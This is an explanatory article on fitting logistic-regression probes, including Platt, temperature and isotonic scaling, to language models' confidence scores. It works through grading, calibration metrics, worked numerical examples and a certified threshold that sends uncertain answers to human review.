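# Logistic-regression probes that relate language models' confidence scores to answer correctness

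## Confidence scores, correctness labels and the logistic curve between them

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token, but none of these is the probability that the finished answer is correct. To estimate that probability, researchers usually start with a confidence score, which is any number from the model's output or internals that should rise with the chance of a correct answer. They then grade a large set of the model's answers and fit a logistic regression, the standard statistical curve for yes-or-no outcomes, to turn the score into an estimated probability of correctness. A small fitted model of this kind is called a probe. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), for example, use one as a gate in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, letting software act on answers above a threshold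 and sending the rest to a human reviewer.

### One question through the procedure

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. Suppose a model is asked this question along with its confidence as a percentage, and it replies "Michio Sugeno, 90%". The researcher records 0.9 as the confidence score. A grader compares the reply with the reference, finds a match and records a correctness label of 1. Any other name would have received a 0. The rest of the analysis uses only the pair (0.9, 1), not the question's wording.

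After a few thousand questions, there are many answers with scores of 60%, 90% and 100%, some right and some wrong. The regression finds the curve that best describes how the share of right answers changes with the score. The researcher then tests the curve on held-out questions, which were not used in the fit. All answers to the same question have to stay in the same set. If the model answered each question ten times and those answers were divided between the fitting and test sets, the probe's test result would partly reflect having seen the question before.

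### Where the scores come from

Token confidence uses probabilities the model already computes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Every factor is below 1, so the product shrinks as answers get longer, and many researchers average the log-probabilities instead. This average still measures how likely a particular wording is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a claim with many possible phrasings may have a low probability in each of them. For example, "Michio Sugeno" and "It was Michio Sugeno" make the same claim, but they share the probability between them.

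Verbalized confidence avoids this because it refers to the claim rather than its wording. It can be a percentage or a phrase such as "medium confidence". Wei and colleagues request the answer and the percentage together, whereas *Pinocchio* (2026) uses a second prompt that repeats the model's answer and asks how confident the model is. The method needs only text, which is a practical advantage because token probabilities are often unavailable for deployed models (*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, 2026).

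A third score comes from asking the model to judge its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model the question and its proposed answer and offer two options, (A) True and (B) False. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to (A), even if it would answer (B). In one variant, they first show the model five answers it has sampled for the same question. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) computes the score by dividing the probability of the "True" token by the combined probability of the "True" and "False" tokens.

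Measuring agreement among samples requires asking a model the same question repeatedly, so the compute needed grows with the number of samples. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, with random sampling switched on, and used the share of replies that gave the most frequent answer as the confidence score. They grouped replies by matching strings, which can count "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" as two answers. Other researchers group replies by meaning.

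The last source of confidence scores is the model's hidden state, the long vector of numbers that represents each token at each layer. Alves and Vermeersch use the final-layer vector at the last token of the answer. This vector has 2,304 entries in their two-billion-parameter model, and a classifier fitted on graded answers reduces it to a single number, the score. Kadavath and colleagues also read a score, P(IK) for "I know", at the end of the question, before the model has proposed any answer.

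| Score | How to obtain it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Ask for a percentage or a phrase | Text only |
| Agreement among samples | Ask many times and count the commonest answer | Text only, at many times the cost |
| Token confidence | Combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | Ask whether the answer is true and read the probability of "True" | Token probabilities |
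| Hidden-state reading | Run a fitted classifier on internal activations | Model weights |

*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) divides methods only into white-box and black-box, and counts token probabilities as white-box. But some commercial services return token probabilities while keeping the weights closed, so three levels of access describe practice better than two.

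Where a score can be read also depends on the kind of model. A reasoning model is trained to write a long reasoning trace before its final answer, while a non-reasoning model answers directly or after a short explanation. A trace provides thousands of tokens at which to read a hidden state, and a score can use the probabilities of either the trace or the answer. Some Qwen3 models don't fit neatly into either group, because they have a non-thinking mode that skips the trace but runs on the same weights. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) therefore distinguishes these models from the two of its eight models that had no reasoning training.

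### How an answer gets its label

The regression predicts the grader's labels, so the grading rule is part of what "correct" means. Multiple-choice and mathematics tests require little judgement, because the grader compares option letters or final numbers put into a common format. Free-text answers are harder to grade. For SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage, Alves and Vermeersch accept an answer that contains the reference or has enough words in common with it (a token-level F1 score of at least 0.8). Wei and colleagues use another language model to compare replies with the reference and grade them as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because the regression needs a binary label, whoever fits the curve must either drop the replies graded "not attempted" or count them as wrong. These two choices can give quite different curves for a model that often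 declines to answer.

Graders and reference answers both contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grading model on two. They estimated that around 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found a higher share while cleaning the benchmark for *SimpleQA Verified*. At one stage they removed 101 of 1,218 non-duplicate questions because the question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted. That share is probably higher than in the full benchmark, because their earlier filters favoured questions that several leading models had all missed, which can happen when the reference answer is wrong. They also ran the grading model ten times on each reply and found that its grades varied for some, including replies that added correct detail beyond the reference and near misses on numbers, such as 180 stars an hour where the reference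 had 200.

Random labelling errors flatten the fitted curve. If a grader flips 3% of labels at every confidence score, answers that are right 98% of the time are labelled correct only about 95% of the time, and the curve is fitted to those labels. Larger error rates distort the curve more. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) warns of severe bias in the estimates of a logistic regression that ignores mislabelled outcomes.

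Grading errors are worse when they correlate with the confidence score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, graded the same answers with seven different rules. Several common rules based on word overlap penalised long answers, including correct ones. The probability of the whole token sequence also falls with length, so it predicted the grader's mistakes and looked like a better confidence score than it was. Answer length alone looked competitive as a confidence score under these rules, but it came last when a language model graded the answers. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend grading with language models, but they advise checking them against human graders first and warn against using the same model to grade and to supply the score. Exact matching of numbers or option letters has no built-in preference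 for short answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* identifies one exception, which arises when the grader cannot extract an option from a reply and marks it wrong. If this happens more often with long replies, the length bias returns.

A lucky guess is accurately labeled as correct, even though the model didn't know the answer. On a four-option question, a model that knows the answer with probability k and otherwise guesses blindly is right with probability k + (1 − k)/4, which never drops below 0.25. Guesses can also succeed on free-text questions. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100, where random picks would be right about three times in four. The fitted curve estimates the chance of a right answer, lucky guesses included, so it is too high if read as the chance that the model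 knows the answer.

### The curve itself

With s for the score and p for the estimated probability that the answer is correct, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·s)))

The probe multiplies the score by a slope b, adds an intercept a, and passes the sum through an S-shaped function that maps any number to a probability p between 0 and 1. The slope stretches or compresses the scores, and the intercept shifts them all by the same amount. Fitting the probe means choosing the a and b that make the observed labels most probable. This is the same as minimising the sum of −[y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)] over the graded answers, where y is the label.

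When the score is already a probability c, researchers often convert it to log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), before the fit. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* does this with stated confidence. The quiz answer at 90%, for example, has log-odds of about 2.2. If the fit on other questions had given an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.6, the input to the logistic curve would be −0.5 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 0.82, and the corrected probability would be about 69%. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so it has to be lowered to something like 99% first. *Pinocchio* avoids this problem by using the raw stated number in the regression, and in another version adds the logarithm of the answer's length as a second input.

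All of these are score probes, which are logistic regressions on one or a few confidence scores. The version with one score, a slope and an intercept is called Platt scaling. One alternative is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant and has no intercept. Another is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases instead of an S-shaped curve.

A hidden-state probe uses the same formula with a vector in place of the single score. Each of the 2,304 entries in Alves and Vermeersch's vector gets its own weight, so with the intercept there are 2,305 parameters to fit instead of two. A score probe attaches probabilities to the ranking of answers that the score already provides, while a hidden-state probe has to learn the ranking from the labels and can much more easily fit chance patterns in the training questions. Alves and Vermeersch leave the language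 model frozen, whereas Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model together with their P(IK) classifier, so their score reflects what fine-tuning added as well as what was already in the model.

The method predates language models. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 proposed regressing outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted probabilities. *Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time* (2020) describes its original purpose as checking, on test data, whether predictions and outcomes agree. Platt (1999) instead wanted to convert the outputs of a support vector machine, a type of classifier then in wide use, into probabilities. Platt trained the machine first and then fitted an S-curve with two parameters to its outputs.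 Researchers now apply the same step to language models. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fits a slope and an intercept to P(True) on mathematics questions. For its token-based scores it fits only a temperature, also under the heading of Platt scaling, so a fit with that name may not have an intercept.

### Measuring how good the probabilities are

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed accuracy. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives a simple example in which ten cases all have a confidence of 0.7 and seven turn out right, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated on them. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its scale. A model that states 52% for every right answer and 51% for every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated,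 because the observed accuracies at those scores are 100% and 0%.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. When AUROC is computed across many questions, a score can do well simply by being lower on hard questions. Within-question AUROC removes this effect by comparing only answers to the same question.

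Expected calibration error (ECE) is the common summary of calibration. It groups answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose one bin has 60 answers with a mean confidence of 0.9, of which 80% are right, and another has 40 answers with a mean confidence of 0.5, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.08. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while others use ten bins of equal width, and the two methods can give different values for the same scores.

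The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the correctness label, so lower is better. The 90% prediction on the quiz question contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise the score. Alves and Vermeersch include a baseline that always predicts the overall accuracy, which was about 81% on their 10,705 validation answers. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.16, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every answer the same probability.

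## What the mathematics of the fitted curve guarantees

When a confidence score c is already a probability, the curve that researchers usually fit is

P(correct) = sigmoid(a·logit(c) + b)

Here logit(c) is the log-odds of the score, and the sigmoid is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds back into a probability. The slope is a and the intercept is b, as in most papers on Platt scaling. The general formula in the previous section used the letters the other way round.

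The slope a and intercept b are easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The curve raises the odds to the power a and then multiplies them by e^b. If a = 1 and b = 0, every score stays the same, so these are the ideal values for a calibrated score. That is why Alves and Vermeersch fit to log-odds. A logistic curve in the raw score, as in *Pinocchio*, always changes some calibrated scores, because no slope and intercept can make an S-curve match the straight line P(correct) = c.

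A slope below 1 pulls probabilities towards one half. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, and a = 0.5 takes the square root, which gives odds of 3 and a probability of 75%. A score of 0.1 becomes 25%. So a fitted slope below 1 means that the scores were too extreme. A slope above 1 pushes probabilities away from one half. With a = 2, a score of 0.6 becomes 69% and a score of 0.9 becomes 99%. So a fitted slope above 1 means that the scores were not extreme enough.

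The slope has to be estimated from graded data. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a fixed slope of √3 with no intercept on language models' probability forecasts, on the theory that these forecasts tend to be too close to 0.5. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.152 to 0.154.

The intercept moves all the scores in the same direction. With a = 1 and b = −1.1, the curve divides the odds by 3, so 0.9 becomes 75% and 0.6 becomes 33%.

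### Two hundred answers worked through

Suppose a model gives 100 answers a score of 0.9, and 70 of them are right. It gives another 100 answers a score of 0.6, and 50 of them are right. With two score levels and two parameters, the curve can pass exactly through both observed shares, and no other curve makes the labels more probable. The slope and intercept therefore solve two equations:

2.197a + b = 0.847 (the log-odds of 0.9 and of 0.7)

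0.405a + b = 0 (the log-odds of 0.6 and of 0.5)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1.792a = 0.847, so a ≈ 0.47 and b ≈ −0.19. The scores were too extreme, and the curve replaces 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.5. The table also shows a fit that holds the slope at 1 and adjusts only the intercept, which gives b ≈ −0.81.

| | Raw scores | Intercept only (a = 1) | Slope and intercept |
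|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for answers scored 0.9 (70% right) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Probability for answers scored 0.6 (50% right) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Mean probability (60% right overall) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.255 | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| AUROC | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.604 |

The raw ECE is the average of two gaps, 0.20 and 0.10. For the Brier score, a right answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so that group averages (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81)/100 = 0.25. The group at 0.6 averages (50 × 0.16 + 50 × 0.36)/100 = 0.26, so the overall Brier score is 0.255. After the full fit, the groups average 0.21 and 0.25, and the overall score is 0.230.

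AUROC compares each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones, for 9,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 70 × 50 = 3,500 pairs. The scores are tied in 70 × 30 + 50 × 50 = 4,600 pairs, and a tie counts as half. AUROC is therefore 5,800/9,600, or 0.604, in all three columns, because neither correction changes which of two answers scores higher.

The ECE of exactly 0 overstates how well the curve is calibrated, because it was computed on the same answers used to fit the curve. With 200 answers, the slope is also rather uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.80.

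### The sign of the intercept

With the slope held at 1, a negative intercept b means the model is overconfident on average. Fitting sets b so that the mean of sigmoid(logit(c) + b) equals the accuracy. At b = 0 that mean is the mean confidence, and it increases with b. If mean confidence is above accuracy, as in the example (0.75 against 0.60), b has to be negative.

Lane's review of calibration metrics reverses the rule above, stating that a positive intercept indicates overconfidence. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, makes the same mistake. The rule agrees with van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), who reason in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that a negative intercept means the predictions need lowering and so were too high. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an example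 with a positive intercept in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They tested a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its intercept was +0.81, and they found 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted.

The intercept's sign is only safe to read this way when the slope is fixed at 1. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to an intercept fitted together with the slope, which can mislead when the slope is far from 1. Suppose a model is right on 75% of the answers it scores at 0.9 and 80% of those it scores at 0.99. It is overconfident at both levels, but the joint fit gives a slope of a = 0.12 and an intercept of b = +0.84, so the rule would wrongly classify it as underconfident. In a joint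 fit, b is the corrected log-odds for a score of 0.5, which this model never gave. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) avoids the problem by estimating the slope in one fit and the intercept in another, with the slope fixed at 1 in the second.

### What maximum likelihood fixes and class weights undo

An ordinary logistic regression always gets the average right on its own training data. The best intercept is the one at which the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero, and that condition works out as

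Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

where yᵢ is the correctness label of answer i and pᵢ its fitted probability. The fitted probabilities therefore add up to the number of right answers. In the example, 100 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.5 = 120. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* calls this the balance property of unpenalised logistic regression. The matching condition for the slope is Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)·logit(cᵢ) = 0, so the errors have no linear trend left in the log-odds.

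Fitting the same kind of curve to the fitted probabilities, on the same answers, therefore gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 "by definition", as *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) puts it. These ideal values are evidence of calibration only when they come from held-out answers. Even on the training data, they don't guarantee an ECE of zero, because the true relation between score and accuracy may not have the shape of the curve.

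Many software packages penalize large slopes. *Pinocchio* uses scikit-learn's default setting, which penalizes the slope but not the intercept, so the first condition still holds but the second does not.

Class weights also break the first condition. Researchers use them when one label is much more common than the other, so that the rarer label counts for more in the fit. If each correct answer counts w times as much as an incorrect one, the regression fits odds that are w times the true odds, and the intercept shifts by ln w. Alves and Vermeersch trained their hidden-state probe on answers that were about 75% correct and gave each correct answer a weight of about one third, which lowers the intercept by 1.1. The probe should then assign a probability of about 75% to an answer with a true 90% chance of being right.

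Alves and Vermeersch found that their probe was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.22. This was partly due to the weights and partly due to more lenient grading in validation, where questions had several reference answers instead of the one used in training. Grading the validation answers against a single reference cut the squared calibration error by about half. Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.22 to 0.006.

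Medical statisticians have measured the same shift for resampling, which balances the classes by dropping or duplicating cases. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues predicted ovarian cancer from 2,695 training cases, of which 518 were malignant. Balancing the classes multiplies the odds of cancer by 2,177/518, or 4.2, so the intercept on test data should be about −ln 4.2 = −1.44. It was between −1.32 and −1.50, compared with about 0.05 without balancing. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 either way. Balancing made the predictions too high because cancer was the rarer outcome. Correct answers are usually the more common outcome for a language model, so balancing makes the predictions too low.

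A second fit usually restores the calibration lost to resampling. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) restored it to about its original level with one Platt or isotonic step. But researchers can miss the loss if they don't measure calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular resampling method, found no calibration measure in any of the 71 empirical studies it covered. It also describes simulations in which recalibration did not always work.

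### Scores of exactly 0 or 100%

Lowering a stated 100% and raising a stated 0% before the fit matters because such extreme scores can be common. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that 100% was the most common confidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-30B stated on the MMLU knowledge test. Gemini's three most common values covered 91.5% of its answers.

Two medical prediction studies, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* and *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action*, limit probabilities to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. For stated confidence, the choice of limits can change the fitted curve a good deal. Suppose answers at 100% are right 85% of the time and answers at 90% are right 70% of the time. If the researcher lowers 100% to 99%, the slope is 0.37 and the curve corrects a stated 60% to 55%. If the researcher lowers it to 99.9999%,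 the slope is 0.08 and the curve corrects the same 60% to 67%. Both curves match the observed accuracy at 90% and 100% exactly and differ only between those two levels and below 90%. Slopes from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both treated 100% in the same way.

For isotonic regression, *Pinocchio* limits the output instead, to between 0.01 and 0.99.

### Splitting the Brier score

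The Brier score fell by 0.025 in the worked example while AUROC stayed where it was. A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where the improvement came from. It splits the score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each score level, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy. It is high when the score separates answers that are mostly right from answers that are mostly wrong. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, so it depends on the answers and not on the score.

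Overall accuracy in the example is 0.6, so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The two levels have accuracies of 0.7 and 0.5, each 0.1 away from 0.6, so resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. Before the fit, reliability is (0.2² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.025, and the raw Brier score is 0.025 − 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.255. The full fit removes the reliability term, which lowers the score to 0.230. A constant prediction of 0.6 would score 0.240, so the raw confidence scores did worse than the constant even though they contained some information.

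Alves and Vermeersch found the same thing in their data. Their hidden-state probe had a Brier score of 0.16, the same as a constant prediction, and the confidence that the model stated with its answer was barely better, at 0.15. The probe had the highest resolution of any method they tested (0.064), but a reliability error of 0.07 cancelled it. The stated confidence had almost no reliability error (0.006) but little resolution (0.012). Platt scaling lowered the probe's Brier score to 0.09 and left the stated confidence at 0.15. Before scaling, the Brier scores were nearly equal and the probe had the higher ECE (0.22, against 0.07 for stated confidence), so a reader comparing either metric would not have known that the probe would be better after scaling.

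The split is exact only if many answers share each score. Lane points out that when every score is different, each answer forms its own level, so resolution equals uncertainty and reliability equals the Brier score. Researchers then group the scores into bins and accept a small error. Stated confidence rarely needs binning because models use so few values.

### What an increasing curve cannot change

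If g is a strictly increasing function, then g(cᵢ) > g(cⱼ) exactly when cᵢ > cⱼ, and tied scores stay tied. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so applying g to every score leaves it unchanged.

For the same reason, the correction leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. This curve describes a system that accepts answers at or above a confidence threshold and refers the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The answers with c ≥ t are exactly those with g(c) ≥ g(t), so the system can select the same sets of answers before and after the correction. In the worked example, it can accept the 100 higher-scoring answers with a risk of 30% or all 200 with a risk of 40%. The correction moves the threshold for the first option from 0.9 to 0.7 but adds no new options.

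Platt scaling is strictly increasing when its slope is positive, so it preserves the ranking of answers by confidence score. A negative slope reverses the ranking, and a slope of zero gives every answer the same probability. This guarantee also assumes one curve and one score. The ranking can change if a researcher fits separate curves to two tasks and pools the results, or adds answer length as a second input.

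After the correction, the threshold corresponds to a probability that an answer is correct. Someone who wants to accept only answers with at least a 70% chance of being right can set the threshold at 0.7. But if the score is unrelated to correctness, fitting a curve to it won't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Where temperature scaling fails

Temperature scaling with a constant T is the same curve with a = 1/T and b = 0. In the worked example, T ≈ 2.6 does almost as well as the full fit, giving corrected scores of 0.70 and 0.54 and an ECE of 0.02. It does this well only because half of the answers in the lower group were right. If 20 of those 100 answers had been right, the best correction would have been from 0.6 to 0.2, which no temperature can produce. A score of 0.6 has positive log-odds, and dividing them by a positive T leaves them positive, so the corrected score stays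 above 0.5.

Jianru Shen's *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (August 2026) turns this into a general limit. Suppose all of a model's scores are above one half and its accuracy is below one half. At any temperature, every corrected score is still above one half, so their mean is too. ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, because gaps in separate bins can cancel in the overall mean but not in a sum of absolute values. ECE is therefore always greater than 0.5 minus the accuracy, which is 0.25 for a model that is right 25% of the time. An intercept removes the limit, since a negative b can take a probability below one half.

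The limit applies to a temperature on a single confidence score. A temperature on the logits of a four-option question instead spreads the probability over the options and can bring the top option's probability down towards 25%.

Shen tested this on eleven instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions. Each model gave an option letter and a whole-number confidence. Shen fitted the curves on 200 questions per task and tested them on another 1,271 from ARC and 617 from TruthfulQA. The version of TruthfulQA in the study listed the correct option first on all 817 questions, so Shen shuffled the options before running any model. Otherwise, a model that always chose the first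 letter would have had a perfect score.

Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which varied little between models. The table shows seven of the 22 model-task combinations.

| Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC of raw score | Raw ECE | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature |
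|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.477 | 0.631 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.283 |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.519 | 0.401 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.055 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.509 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9% | 0.579 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
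| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.629 | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.119 |

Gemma3-1B on ARC is the clearest case. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, close to the limit of 0.245 for its accuracy, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Its AUROC was 0.516, barely above chance, and Platt scaling did not change it. The Platt-scaled scores are well calibrated mainly because they are all close to 0.25, which is roughly how often the model is right.

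In eight of the 22 combinations, the best temperature was at or above 100, the top of the search range. Shen reports that all eight ended within one percentage point of the theoretical limit, but in the study's table only five did. Gemma3-1B was above the limit by 1.7 points on ARC and 1.5 on TruthfulQA, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was above it by 3.0 points on TruthfulQA. The cap on the temperature may explain these gaps. If the software lowers a stated 100% only to 99.9999%, a temperature of 100 still leaves it at 53%.

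The paper also overstates the benefit of Platt scaling a little. It says that Platt scaling improved results in every combination and always beat temperature scaling. In the table, Platt scaling made Qwen2.5-14B slightly worse on ARC, and temperature scaling had the lower ECE in six combinations. Temperature scaling's advantage in those six was at most 0.02, whereas Platt scaling's advantage on the three weakest models was between 0.15 and 0.23.

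### Platt scaling against isotonic regression

Platt scaling assumes that the relation between score and accuracy has one particular shape, whereas isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. If a higher score level has lower accuracy than the one below it, isotonic regression merges the two. If the results in the worked example were reversed, with 50 right at 0.9 and 70 right at 0.6, isotonic regression would give all 200 answers a probability of 0.6. Platt scaling would fit a negative slope and rank the answers scored 0.6 above those scored 0.9.

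In Shen's data, isotonic regression merged an average of 20.2 distinct score levels into 5.3, and in the worst cases into one, while Platt scaling kept them all. Isotonic regression had the lower ECE in 12 of the 22 combinations, Platt scaling in seven, and three were tied. The choice between them therefore depends on how the scores will be used. A system that accepts answers above a threshold has fewer possible thresholds when levels are merged.

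New ties can also change AUROC. In *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics for differentiating tumor positive disease*, a study of brain scans, Platt scaling left AUROC at 0.887 and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.871. The isotonic version had a slightly better Brier score, 0.127 against 0.132.

Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling because it can more easily fit noise. The documentation in Debian's copy of scikit-learn's *calibration.py* advises against it with far fewer than 1,000 samples. With more data, isotonic regression can outperform Platt scaling. *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma* used 1,638 calibration cases. For its best model, isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 0.0145 to 0.0123, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.0238. The model was already nearly calibrated, so a logistic curve fitted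 to the log-odds could have left it almost unchanged. The increase may therefore have come from fitting to the raw probability.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that Platt scaling on log-odds calibrated language models' confidence consistently better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a method that corrects each bin separately. Garcia and colleagues use beta calibration, which gives ln(c) and ln(1 − c) separate weights, so the curve can bend differently at the two ends with only one more parameter than Platt scaling.

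### A certificate for the error rate

With a calibrated threshold of 0.8, at least 80% of the accepted answers should be right, but 200 questions are a small sample. Shen therefore adds a guarantee based on the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact upper limit on an error rate. If n calibration answers are above a threshold and k of them are wrong, the bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a 5% probability. If the true rate were any higher, k or fewer errors would be even less likely.

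Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely. To allow for this, Shen divides the 5% by the number of candidate thresholds, which is the number of distinct confidence values in the calibration set. The procedure then chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the permitted risk. If no threshold qualifies, the system refers every question to a person. The same 200 questions can be used to fit the Platt curve and to compute the certificate, because an increasing curve does not change which answers a threshold accepts. This argument does not cover isotonic regression, which uses the labels to decide which levels to merge.

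The requirement is strict because each of the 20 candidate thresholds is allowed only a 0.25% chance of a false pass. If all 200 calibration answers are above the threshold, at most 24 (12%) can be wrong for a permitted risk of 20%, and at most eight (4%) for a permitted risk of 10%. The most accurate combination in the study, Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, was wrong on 8.2% of the test questions. None of the 22 combinations passed at 10%.

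Three model-dataset pairs passed at the 20% limit. On ARC, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the test questions with an actual error rate of 8.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3% with an error rate of 10.8%. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 43.6% with an error rate of 14.2%. Most of the other pairs failed because the models made too many errors and their confidence was too weak a signal to filter those errors out. AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655 across the study. Chance probably affected results near the limit. Gemma3-12B failed on ARC although its test accuracy, 89.2%, was higher than that of Qwen2.5-7B, which passed.

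The certificate assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. To test what happens when they don't, Shen chose thresholds on ARC for a 20% error rate and applied them to TruthfulQA. The table shows the share of answers accepted and how far the error rate exceeded 20%, first with raw scores and then with a separate temperature for each task.

| Model | Accepted, raw | Excess error, raw | Accepted, with temperature | Excess error, with temperature |
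|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 10.8 points | 100.0% | 10.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 1.3 points | 100.0% | 1.5 points |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 29.6 points | 97.9% | 29.9 points |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 30.6 points | 0.0% | none accepted |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 12.6 points | 34.8% | 0.9 points |

All five models exceeded the limit with raw scores. Qwen2.5-7B did so because its ARC threshold accepted nearly every question, and the model is wrong on 30.8% of TruthfulQA questions, 10.8 points above the limit. Correcting for such a fall in accuracy requires at least a lower intercept, and temperature scaling has no intercept. Separate temperatures helped only Gemma3-12B, which then accepted about a third of the questions and came within a point of the limit. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.640, the highest of the five models, so a better-placed threshold could separate some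 of its correct answers from its wrong ones. Llama3.1-8B's AUROC was 0.519, close to chance, so a better-placed threshold could barely reduce its error rate.

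## Experiments that fit correctness to one or several output scores

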